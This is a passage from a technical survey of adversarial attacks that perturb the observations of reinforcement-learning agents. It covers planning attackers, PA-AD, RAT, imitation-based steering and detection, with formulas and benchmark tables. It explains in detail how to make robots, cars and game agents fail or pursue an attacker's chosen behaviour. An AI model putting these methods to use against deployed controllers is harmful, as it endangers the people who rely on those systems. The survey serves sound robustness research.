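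Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on teams that had trained against a variety of attackers, but this training hardly helped. AdapAM still reduced the win rate to zero in the four smaller games and from 84% to 29% in the 27-against-30 battle.

They also ran a detector that predicts each agent's actions and flags unlikely ones. Its F1 score combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector would score 1. The detector scored 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM, 0.57 to 0.81 against the attacks on fixed or selected agents, and 0.82 to 0.92 against noise on every agent. AdapAM was hardest to detect in the 27-against-30 battle.

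These scores may exaggerate the difference between AdapAM and the noise attack. If the detector judges each agent separately, one that always raised the alarm would score 1 when every agent is under attack, but only about 0.07 when one agent in 27 is. AdapAM's scores of 0.57 to 0.71 in the smaller environments also mean that the detector caught many of its attacks.

### When the surrogate disagrees with the agent

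AdapAM's attacker optimises perturbations on surrogates, then uses them against the real agents. The margin loss reaches zero as soon as the chosen action has the highest score on the surrogate, however narrow its lead, so a small difference between the surrogate and the real agent can make the attack fail. Requiring a larger margin would make the perturbation bigger but more likely to transfer. Chen and colleagues measure the damage to the team, but this does not show how often the agents took the chosen actions.

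Behzadan and Munir tested whether perturbations transfer between networks by training a second Q-network with a similar architecture on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations computed on the first network also affected the second. These conditions favour the attacker, who would normally have to collect separate data and guess the architecture. Affecting a network's choice is also easier than making it choose a particular action, so the success rate for inducing a chosen action may be lower than 70%.

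The corridor example shows how much such failures matter. Suppose each attempt to make the robot move back succeeds 70% of the time, and the robot moves forward whenever an attempt fails. A plan that requires two successes in a row works only 49% of the time, but an attacker who tries again after each failure makes the robot fall before it reaches the goal about 99% of the time. This attacker's success rate drops to 71% if each attempt works 50% of the time, and to 18% if each works 30% of the time.

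Fan and colleagues observed a similar effect in traffic. When they allowed their trained attackers more attempts during testing, collisions increased, which they attribute to later perturbations making up for earlier failures.

The corridor calculation assumes that failures are independent. But a surrogate may be wrong about the same observation every time, and then repeating the attempt in the same situation will not help. The attacker needs to notice the failure and choose a different action, or wait until the agent reaches a situation where the surrogate and the agent's network agree.

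## The most damaging sequence of perturbations over an episode

An attacker who picks a new action to induce at every time step needs a way to compare the options. The attacker can use the agent's own $Q$ values, which estimate the return from each action, but the action with the lowest value is not always the most damaging, because the harm an action does may depend on what the attacker does next.

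### When the lowest-valued action is the wrong choice

Suppose an agent can move right, move left or stay still. Moving right takes it straight to its goal, for a return of 10. Staying still wastes time and reduces the return to 8, whatever the attacker does next. Moving left takes the agent to the edge of a pit. If the attack stops there, the agent walks back and still gets a return of 9, but if the attacker induces one more move, the agent falls in.

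| Induced action | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 10 |
| Left | 9 | −15 |
| Stay | 8 | 8 |

The agent's $Q$ values are the returns it would get if the attack stopped after the chosen action. An attacker who relies on these values induces "stay", and the agent loses 2 points. The agent would lose 25 points if the attacker planned ahead and induced "left" instead.

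The $Q$ values in this example are exact, but they are calculated as if the attack ends after one action. Qiaoben and colleagues raised this objection to earlier targeted attacks.

Planning helps the attacker here even if the second perturbation is unreliable. If that perturbation works with probability $p$, the expected return after moving left is $9 - 24p$, which is less than 8 when $p$ exceeds about 4%.

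Sun and colleagues prove that other short-sighted attacks have the same weakness. They consider attacks that make the agent's best action less likely, make its worst action more likely, minimise the expected $Q$ value, or change the action probabilities as much as possible. For each, they construct a small environment in which the attack can miss the most damaging result.

One of these environments has two stages, illustrated here with made-up numbers. The agent first chooses between a risky branch and a safe one. In the risky branch, the right action earns 10 and the wrong one −10. In the safe branch, the right action earns 6 and the wrong one 4. The agent picks the right action 90% of the time, so the risky branch is worth 8 and the safe one 5.8. If the attacker can reduce that 90% to 40%, the risky branch is worth −2 and the safe one 4.8. The attacker should therefore push the agent towards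 the risky branch, which it already prefers, but a lowest-$Q$ attack pushes it towards the safe one. The proofs show that short-sighted attacks can fail in this way, but not how often.

### Attacks based on a value estimate

In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues argued that keeping an agent from its best action does not necessarily lead to a low total reward. Their critic-based attack aims for the action with the lowest $Q$ value instead. In Sun and colleagues' notation, it looks for the observation that minimises

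$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, Q(s,a), \qquad \hat s \in B(s)$$

The false observation $\hat s$ affects only the agent's choice of action, while $Q$ gives the value of each action in the true state $s$. The attacker reduces this sum with several steps of gradient descent, taking $Q$ from the critic network learned during the agent's training.

That critic learns mostly from actions that the agent takes, so it may misjudge the bad actions that interest an attacker. PPO and A2C normally train a different kind of critic, which rates situations rather than individual actions, so Sun and colleagues could not use the lowest-$Q$ attack on their PPO and A2C agents.

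In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed the robust Sarsa attack, which replaces the agent's critic with a new and more stable estimate of the fixed agent's $Q$ values. The attacker trains this estimate with a method based on Sarsa, a standard algorithm for estimating a policy's $Q$ values from its behaviour. The new estimate can correct the critic's errors, but it still rests on the assumption that the attack ends after one action. In the example above, even a perfect estimate would lead the attacker to induce "stay".

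### The attacker's own decision problem

The same 2020 paper shows what a planning attacker should compute. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states of the environment, and the attacker's "actions" are the false observations. Showing the agent $\hat s$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

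The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's:

$$\hat R(s, \hat s, s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The fraction is the agent's average reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, weighted by how likely each action was to have caused the move. The attacker instead receives a large negative reward for any observation outside $B(s)$, so the best attacker never uses one.

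The agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the standard theory of Markov decision processes applies. Under mild conditions, a best attacker exists, and it can follow a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. This makes the attacker's problem easier than the agent's, because an agent under attack may have no policy that is best in every state.

The agent's expected return under the best attacker satisfies

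$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big)$$

This is the equation for a fixed attacker with a minimum added. One can solve it by starting with any set of values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the values converge if the discount factor is below 1.

In the pit example, suppose the calculation starts from the agent's unattacked values. In the first round, "stay" looks like the most damaging action, because the edge of the pit still has its unattacked value of 9. That round lowers the edge's value to −15, so "left" becomes the most damaging action in the second round. A lowest-$Q$ attack amounts to stopping after the first round.

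### Training the attacker

Solving the equation directly requires a known environment with few enough states to list. For larger problems, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second policy to solve the attacker's problem by trial and error. The training loop works as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s_t$ and draws a perturbation $\Delta_t$.
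2. The attacker adds it to the state and projects the result into $B(s_t)$, as in PGD.
3. The agent receives the altered observation and draws its action.
4. The environment returns the agent's reward $r_t$ and moves to $s_{t+1}$.
5. The attacker stores $(s_t, \Delta_t, -r_t, s_{t+1})$.
6. After a batch of time steps, a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the attacker's network. The agent's weights stay fixed.

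Zhang and colleagues used PPO for the updates. The attacker needs the true state, the agent's reward and a lot of training, but not the agent's weights or gradients. When Sun and colleagues later timed this attack, they trained the attacker for two million time steps on smaller robots and five million on a four-legged one.

After training, the attacker produces each perturbation with a single pass through its network. The attack is fast because it computes no gradient and does not iterate on the observation.

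Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained attacker, because a neural network trained by trial and error may miss the best attack. The theory also assumes that the agent responds only to its current observation. An agent with memory can react to earlier false observations too, so Zhang and colleagues used an attacker network with memory against such agents.

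Limiting the number of perturbed time steps would also change the problem, because the state would then include the number of attacks left, as it does for the driving attacker that Fan and colleagues trained.

### An agent without a neural network

Zhang and colleagues built a gridworld to show that neural networks' sensitivity to small input changes, the usual explanation for these attacks, is only part of the problem. The agent moves between squares to reach a target, which earns 1 point and ends the game, and it loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. It stores its policy in a table with an entry for every square instead of using a neural network.

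Without an attack, the agent reaches the target easily. The attacker may report any of the four neighbouring squares as the agent's position. Against the best attacker, which Zhang and colleagues computed, the agent repeatedly entered a trap and never reached the target. They give the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 even an agent that entered a trap at every time step would lose at most 10 points.

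Every entry in the table is correct for its square, but the policy fails because the best move on one square can be disastrous on the next, and the agent cannot tell that the reported position is false. A smoother or more accurate network would not solve this, but memory can help. Zhang and colleagues also computed a policy that uses past observations, and it earned close to the full reward against this attacker.

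### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the learned attacker on four simulated robots trained with PPO. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. MAD is the maximal action difference attack.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
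| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The learned attacker did the most damage to every robot. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the robust Sarsa attack nearly stopped the robot, while the learned attacker made it move backwards. Planning should produce this difference, because making a robot walk the wrong way reduces its future reward more than stopping it does.

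The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learned attacker received more tuning. Its result is the best from 100 to 200 trained attackers, while the robust Sarsa result is the best from 30 trained value estimates. The larger search may partly explain the learned attacker's lead of 158 points on Hopper and 250 on Walker2d, but the gaps of more than 1,100 points on the other two robots are harder to explain this way.

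Zhang and colleagues also tested a "snooping" attack, which has no access to the agent's weights. It trains a surrogate on 100 episodes of the agent's play and computes MAD perturbations on the surrogate. On HalfCheetah it reduced the return to 1,637, about as low as MAD did with the real weights. On Ant it was much weaker, reducing the return to 3,668, compared with 1,759 for MAD with the real weights.

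These results date from 2021, and other attacks, including the two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues, have since done more damage to the same kinds of robot.

### Why the critic attack did no better than noise

On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the agent earned a higher return under the critic attack than under random noise, although the attack used gradients and had the same budget. The differences, 417 and 275 points, are small compared with the standard deviations between episodes under noise, which were 1,200 and 1,378. The results therefore don't show that the critic attack was weaker than noise, but they give no sign that it was stronger.

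MAD also uses gradients, and with the same budget it cut HalfCheetah's return to 1,836. The two attacks differ mainly in what they try to change, so the objective must account for most of the gap. A gradient step changes the attacker's chosen score far more effectively than noise does, but this does little to reduce the agent's return if the two are only weakly related.

If PPO's critic rates only situations, it may be such a score, for the same reason Tekgul and Marchal gave for their weak results on robots.

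Noise also comes closer to matching a deliberate attack here than it does on images. Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have 17 sensor readings, and by the earlier formula, a sign step on that many inputs is only about 6 times as effective as typical noise.

The critic attack was effective on Hopper, where it reduced the return to 1,464, well below the 2,101 under noise and close to MAD's result. But a Walker2d agent trained to resist perturbations had a return of 4,875 under the critic attack, almost the same as the 4,867 under noise and higher than the 4,487 without any attack.

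### Dividing the attack between a director and an actor

The learned attacker plans ahead but does not use gradients. This is a serious handicap when observations are images, because the attacker must learn from the reward alone which combinations of pixel changes affect the agent's action. Someone with the agent's weights could get much of this information from a single gradient.

Sun and colleagues combine planning with gradients in PA-AD, short for "policy adversarial actor director". This is their two-part attack mentioned earlier. The director, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a change in the agent's behaviour, and the actor uses gradients to compute the perturbation. (The actor is unrelated to the actor network that some agents use to choose their actions.)

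What the director chooses depends on the agent:

- If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director picks an action and the actor tries to induce it. This is adaptive action induction with a learned rule for choosing the action.
- If the agent draws from a set of actions at random, the director picks the vector $d$ of desired changes in probability, and the actor pushes the probabilities as far as it can in that direction.
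- If actions are continuous, the director picks target values, such as motor forces, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to them as possible.

For an Atari agent that always takes its highest-rated action, the director therefore has at most 18 options at each time step, although it still receives the whole image. This advantage shrinks or disappears when an agent has few sensor readings and many possible actions.

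Like AdapAM's attacker, the director trains on the results of real perturbations, so it can learn to avoid plans that depend on actions it cannot make the agent take.

#### What the optimality theorem assumes

The director chooses the direction of the push but not its size, and Sun and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the best available attack. If an attacker changes the agent's action probabilities in only one state and moves them steadily in one direction, the agent's expected return either keeps rising, keeps falling or stays the same. So if a partial push does harm, a full push does at least as much. At least one of the best attacks therefore pushes as far as the budget allows in every state.

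According to a second theorem, the director and actor together produce the most damaging attack within the budget if the environment is finite, the actor solves its problem exactly and the director has found the best policy in its own decision problem.

None of this is certain in practice. The director is a neural network that may learn a mediocre policy, and the actor used only a single FGSM step in the main tests. For agents with stochastic policies, the actor replaces the exact condition on direction with the two-part objective described earlier.

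Sun and colleagues argue that a director's failure to find a good policy usually matters more than these approximations, and their small tests fit this view. In CartPole, a balancing task with four sensor readings, PA-AD and the learned attacker were equally strong. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the lowest possible return is −200. PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's return to −199.45, while the learned attacker reduced it only to −128 with the same amount of training.

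#### What the experiments found

The Atari tests compared attacks at very small budgets. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes for some of the games. Two of the attacks are designed only to stop the agent from taking its preferred action, one with a single FGSM step and the other with ten iterations and momentum. The lowest-$Q$ attack also uses ten iterations.

| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | Preferred action, one step | Preferred action, ten iterations | Lowest $Q$ | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
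|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 353 | 44 |

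PA-AD did the most damage in all six cases, even though it used one gradient step per observation and two of the other attacks used ten. On Pong with a DQN agent, going from one step to ten lowered the return by 4 points, while adding a director to the one-step attack lowered it by 11. Planning helped less on Seaquest, and on Pong with an A2C agent, where the ten-iteration attack did almost as well as PA-AD.

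The learned attacker, which had worked very well on robots, did about as little damage as random noise in these games. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD, so the likely cause is the size of the space it had to search.

The budgets are very small. The smallest, 0.0002, is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Sun and colleagues suggest that such small budgets are enough because a DQN agent is trained only to estimate $Q$ values accurately, and these may lie close together, whereas a classifier is trained to score the correct label well above the others. In one test, they ran PGD for 100 iterations with a budget of 0.005 to induce a randomly chosen output. The attack succeeded every time on a Pong DQN agent, but only 15% of the time on an image classifier with a similar network.

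On the simulated robots, PA-AD attacked the same agents as the learned attacker, with the same budgets. It reduced returns further on Hopper (160 against 636), Walker2d (804 against 1,086) and especially Ant (−2,580 against −872), which has the most sensor readings, at 111. The learned attacker was stronger on HalfCheetah (−660 against PA-AD's −356), so the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks is too strong. Still, PA-AD was stronger on the other three robots with a smaller search. Sun and colleagues report the best of 50 trained PA-AD attackers.

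PA-AD was also easier to train. On Ant, training took 3.8 hours, compared with 4.9 for the learned attacker. Early in training, the learned attacker adds little more than random noise, whereas PA-AD already pushes the agent's action far from its original choice.

The difference is clearest on Walker2d, where Sun and colleagues trained both attacks with 216 combinations of settings. With most combinations, the learned attacker left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 earned without an attack. Only one combination brought it to between 1,000 and 2,000, so someone who trained a single learned attacker would probably have concluded that this robot was safe. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought the return below 2,000, and half of those brought it below 1,000.

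PA-AD's main disadvantage is that it needs the agent's weights. Sun and colleagues point out that people who test their own agents already have them. An outsider could run PA-AD on a surrogate, but the optimality theorem would no longer apply.

### Choosing which readings to perturb

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work differently. In their attack, STAR, a gradient gives the direction of the perturbation, and a learned network decides how strongly to perturb each sensor reading:

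$$\eta = \epsilon\, M_{\text{soft}}(s)\, \text{sign}(\nabla_s J), \qquad M_{\text{soft}} = \beta M + (1-\beta)(1-M)$$

Here $M$ is 1 for readings that the network classifies as critical and 0 for the rest, and the products apply to each reading separately. With $\beta = 0.8$, critical readings change by 80% of the budget and the others by 20%. The network is trained on the agent's return over whole episodes, so STAR's choice of critical readings takes later steps into account, but the gradient direction still does not.

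A demonstration with a wheeled robot shows why this might help. The robot strayed a little but still reached its goal when the attack perturbed all its readings equally. Concentrating the same budget on the readings from the front made the robot run into hazards and never arrive.

STAR also aims to make the agent visit a wider range of states, taking it out of the familiar ones where it performs well. The idea is plausible because an agent has less practice in states it rarely visits. STAR adds two entropy terms, which measure unpredictability, to the attacker's objective. Minimising them makes both the perturbation and the agent's response more predictable in each state, but it isn't obvious that this would widen the range of states the agent visits.

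The theorem offered in support does not help either. It relies on the quantity

$$\delta = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \big(\pi_\nu(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $d(s)$ measures how often the attacked agent visits state $s$, and $\pi_\nu$ is its behaviour under attack. The action probabilities of both policies add up to 1 in every state, so the inner sum is always zero and $\delta$ is too. According to the theorem, an attack succeeds if $\delta$ is at least as large as a positive multiple of the change in the agent's policy. With $\delta$ equal to zero, only an attack that changes nothing can meet this condition.

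The experimental evidence is better. It comes from tests on two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 episodes for each attack. The table gives the average reward per time step. DI²-FGSM, an iterative attack that randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient, was the strongest of the short-sighted attacks.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PGD, 20 iterations | DI²-FGSM, 20 iterations | STAR |
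|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.947 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR reduced ANYmal's reward by 37%. The paper reports 45%, apparently because it divides by Aliengo's unattacked reward instead of ANYmal's. ANYmal fell about once every 1.3 seconds under STAR, once every 1.7 seconds under PGD and once every 40 seconds without an attack.

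STAR's lead over DI²-FGSM is about four standard errors on ANYmal but only two on Aliengo, so chance could explain more of the lead on Aliengo. The comparison includes no other attack that plans ahead, so we don't know whether STAR is stronger than PA-AD or the learned attacker of 2021.

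## Leading an agent to a chosen state or behaviour

An attacker may want more from an agent than a low return. The attacker may want the agent to reach a particular state, such as a car's arrival at a particular junction, or to follow a particular policy, acting in every situation as some other agent would. The attacker may also want a behaviour that people can recognise but no simple reward describes, such as dancing on one leg. Each of these goals takes a series of suitable actions.

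An agent's return is a poor measure of whether any of these attacks has worked. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, describe a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that minimises the return keeps the robot away from the coins, but does not help an attacker who wants it to hit the bomb. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, imagine an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at one crossing to cause congestion, or drive to a particular shop. The car might lose very little reward in either case.

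An attack that steers an agent can raise its return, in which case a test for lower returns would miss it. Yamabe and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a moderate pace, as an owner might for safety, and then attacked them to make them run faster. The attack raised the return of a half-cheetah from 2,178 to 3,602 and that of a hopper from 1,405 to 3,198.

An attacker trained to minimise the agent's reward also has little reason to lead it to a chosen behaviour. An agent trained to close a window earns little if its arm never touches the window, so the attacker does not need to make it open the window.

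### Planning a route to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack of 2017 tries to bring an agent from its current state $s_t$ to a target state $s_g$ in $H$ time steps. The attacker first plans as if they could control the agent completely, and then uses a perturbation to induce the first action of the plan:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions.
2. Use a video-prediction model to generate the game image that each sequence would lead to.
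3. Keep the 400 sequences whose final images are closest to the target image, and adjust the sampling probabilities to favour their actions. This is the cross-entropy method, and the attacker repeats it for five rounds.
4. Take the best sequence from the last round and compute a Carlini-Wagner perturbation that induces its first action.
5. Let the agent act, discard the rest of the plan, and start again from the new image.

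If $M$ is the prediction model and $A$ a sequence of actions, the planner looks for

$$A^* = \arg\min_A \lVert M(s_t, A) - s_g \rVert_2$$

Because the attacker plans again at every time step, one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack. This takes a lot of computation, since the model has to predict the outcome of 10,000 sequences before each of the agent's moves. The attacker can train this model on recorded play without knowing anything about the agent, and needs the agent's weights only to compute the perturbations.

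Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. To avoid choosing targets by hand, they let the agent play for a while, saved the game, took $H$ random actions and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and attacked. In Ms. Pacman, Pong and Q*bert, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 time steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the model predicted the images less accurately.

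The 70% figure is hard to interpret. An attack counted as successful if the final image was within a fixed Euclidean distance of the target image, and this distance gives little weight to small objects such as the ball in Pong. Lin and colleagues also do not report how often an unattacked agent would have come that close anyway. Random actions often cancel out, so some targets may have been near the starting point.

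Like the enchanting attack, *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) uses a model of the environment to steer a driving agent towards a target state, but it places visual patterns on objects in the scene, so it is not a state-space attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) restarts its search at every time step, as the enchanting attack does, but looks only one step ahead. It learns from demonstrations to predict the next observation, scores the prediction against a safety constraint, and uses gradients on a surrogate to improve the perturbation.

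### Learning the target behaviour from preferences

A target state is easy to specify with an image, but a behaviour such as dancing is not. RAT learns the behaviour from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour. A reward model then learns to give the preferred clips higher scores. If the model's rewards for two clips add up to $R_0$ and $R_1$, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

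$$\frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

For totals of 3 and 2, this is 73%. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward produces an "intention policy", which performs the behaviour itself. A separate attacker network learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy:

$$\min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{int}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

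Here $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's behaviour under attack, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the intention policy, and $h(s)$ is the weight given to state $s$. A third network learns to give more weight to states where training the attacker most improves the victim's actions, as measured by the intention policy's $Q$ estimates.

Early in training, the attacked victim rarely gets far enough into the desired behaviour for the attacker to collect data on the later stages. RAT therefore lets the attacked victim act for a random number of time steps and then hands control to the intention policy for the rest of the episode.

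Bai and colleagues tested RAT on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1. They trained the victims with SAC to operate doors, drawers, windows and taps. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to a different place, and succeeded if the object came within 5 centimetres of that place. In the other, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task. For comparison, they trained the learned attacker and PA-AD to pursue the same goals, using either RAT's learned reward or the true reward. The table gives average success rates over eight tasks.

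| Attack | Reward used in training | Different place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD | Learned | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD | True | 1% | 23% |
| Learned attacker | Learned | 13% | 14% |
| Learned attacker | True | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | Learned | 85% | 91% |

RAT did best in both scenarios, although the learned attacker with the true reward beat it on two of the eight tasks in the first. RAT had one advantage in this comparison because it trains with gradients through the victim's network, and the learned attacker has no access to those gradients.

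Bai and colleagues also removed parts of RAT in four tests. Without the intention policy, its success rate fell from 81–99% to at most 22%. Without the handover during data collection, it fell to 26–68%. The state weights mattered much less, adding 8 to 11 percentage points in two tests and making almost no difference in a third. In the fourth, RAT did better without them.

In the Meta-World tests, a program stood in for people and compared the clips using the true reward, without making mistakes. RAT needed 1,000 to 9,000 of these comparisons per task, and on one drawer task its success rate fell from 97% with 9,000 comparisons to 66% with 3,000. People would be less consistent, so RAT might need more comparisons from them.

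These tasks also have a known reward, so they don't test the kind of behaviour that makes preferences necessary. The evidence on such behaviour comes from attacks on Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded play to predict the next action in a sequence. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, and a two-legged walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. Bai and colleagues show pictures of these behaviours but give no success rates.

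### Imitating demonstrations

Demonstrating a behaviour is often easier than comparing thousands of clips. Yamabe and colleagues' Behavior Imitation Attack uses demonstrations and does not need the victim's weights. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, which AdapAM uses to make surrogates, but here the attacker trains the perturbations directly.

The attacker network works like the learned attacker but has a different reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the victim's behaviour under attack from the demonstrations. Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the attacked victim. The attacker network's reward is then

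$$r = -\log D(s, a)$$

This reward is high when the victim's behaviour looks like the demonstrations. Yamabe and colleagues prove that, for a fixed optimal discriminator, finding the best perturbations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, as it is for the learned attacker.

In the black-box version, the attacker observes the victim's actions. In a "no-box" version, the attacker sees only the sequence of states, and its discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. Both versions still require many practice episodes in which the attacker can alter the victim's observations. Training took about six hours on one powerful GPU.

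Yamabe and colleagues trained PPO agents on ten Meta-World tasks and tried to make each agent perform the opposite task. They standardised the sensor readings and let the attacker change each one by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attacker had 20 demonstrations, though four worked almost as well. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes. PGD pushes the agent's action towards that of a policy trained on the target task, treating each time step separately. PA-AD and the learned attacker train on the true reward for that task.

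| Task induced | PGD | PA-AD | Learned attacker | Imitation, black-box | Imitation, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 8% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 8% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 68% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close tap | 0% | 4% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open tap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Press handle | 16% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
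| Pull handle | 6% | 70% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 4% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 62% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 11% | 39% | 58% | 58% | 55% |

The imitation attack was as successful on average as the learned attacker, and it did not need a reward function. Hiding the victim's actions made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' deterministic physics, which means that the change in state largely reveals the action.

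The learned attacker also did much better here than in Bai and colleagues' tests, averaging 49% on the eight shared tasks, compared with 24% when Bai and colleagues gave it the true reward. The victims and budgets differ, but RAT's large lead may partly reflect weak baselines. Neither study compares the two new attacks directly.

An imitation attack can copy only what its demonstrations contain. When Yamabe and colleagues used a poor window-closing policy with a return of 803 as the demonstrator, the attacked agent's return on that task was 777, compared with 3,962 when the demonstrations were good.

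The attack is also less effective when the agent observes images. In a small maze where the agent received its coordinates, the attack raised the average reward from 0.44 to 0.94, close to the target policy's 0.96. When the agent received images instead, the attack raised the average reward only from 0.37 to 0.48. PA-AD, which uses the agent's gradients, reached 0.92 with images.

### How far steering can go

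*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that the effects of perturbations compound along an agent's path, which does not happen when a classifier labels separate images. A single induced move may therefore put the agent where its own policy leads it to the attacker's target, but a failed attempt can take it off the planned route.

Suppose an attacker wants a robot to move ten squares forward, and each attempt to induce a forward move works 90% of the time. If the attacker has exactly ten time steps, every attempt must succeed, and the chance of reaching the target is 35%. With 12 time steps, the chance rises to 89% if the robot stays still after a failed attempt, but only to 66% if it moves back a square. Replanning therefore works best when there is time to spare and failures are easy to undo.

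A fixed target policy can also fail once the agent has left its usual route. The policy may never have visited the agent's new state, so the action it selects there may be useless even if the attack induces it perfectly. RAT's handover addresses this by training the intention policy from states that the attacked victim has reached.

Replanning does not help if the attacker can't induce the action the plan requires. Unlike PA-AD's director, the enchanting attack's planner does not learn which actions the attacker can induce, so it may repeatedly choose one that the attacker can't.

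Yamabe and colleagues found signs of such obstacles in their PGD tests. At several states along the agent's path, PGD could not bring the agent's action close to the target action. Larger budgets helped in most tasks, but not in drawer opening, even when each reading could change by ten standard deviations. PGD itself may explain part of the failure, since each of its 30 steps was small, at a thirtieth of the budget.

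An attack's success also depends on the starting state. With small budgets, the imitation attack succeeded completely in some episodes of window and drawer closing and failed completely in others. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that some starting positions require actions that the victim rarely takes. They also found attacks hardest when the victim's usual states and actions differed most from those of the target policy. They failed to induce drawer opening, but Bai and colleagues report success rates of 85.5% and 92% for the two drawer tasks in their opposite scenario, which suggests that the task itself is within reach.

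### Protecting the start of an episode

A defender usually doesn't know which behaviour an attacker wants. Yamabe and colleagues therefore derive a limit that holds for any target. Let $\Delta$ be the attacker's gain in average reward per time step, with later time steps discounted, and let $\bar R$ be the largest possible size of that reward. Then

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar R}\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

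where $d_t$ describes the states that the unattacked agent visits at time step $t$. The attacker gains little if perturbations barely change the agent's action probabilities, and changes early in the episode count most.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of only 0.0001 at every time step, the right-hand side is 1, so the theorem allows a gain of $1.41\bar R$. If the attacker's reward is never negative, no attack could gain more than $\bar R$ anyway.

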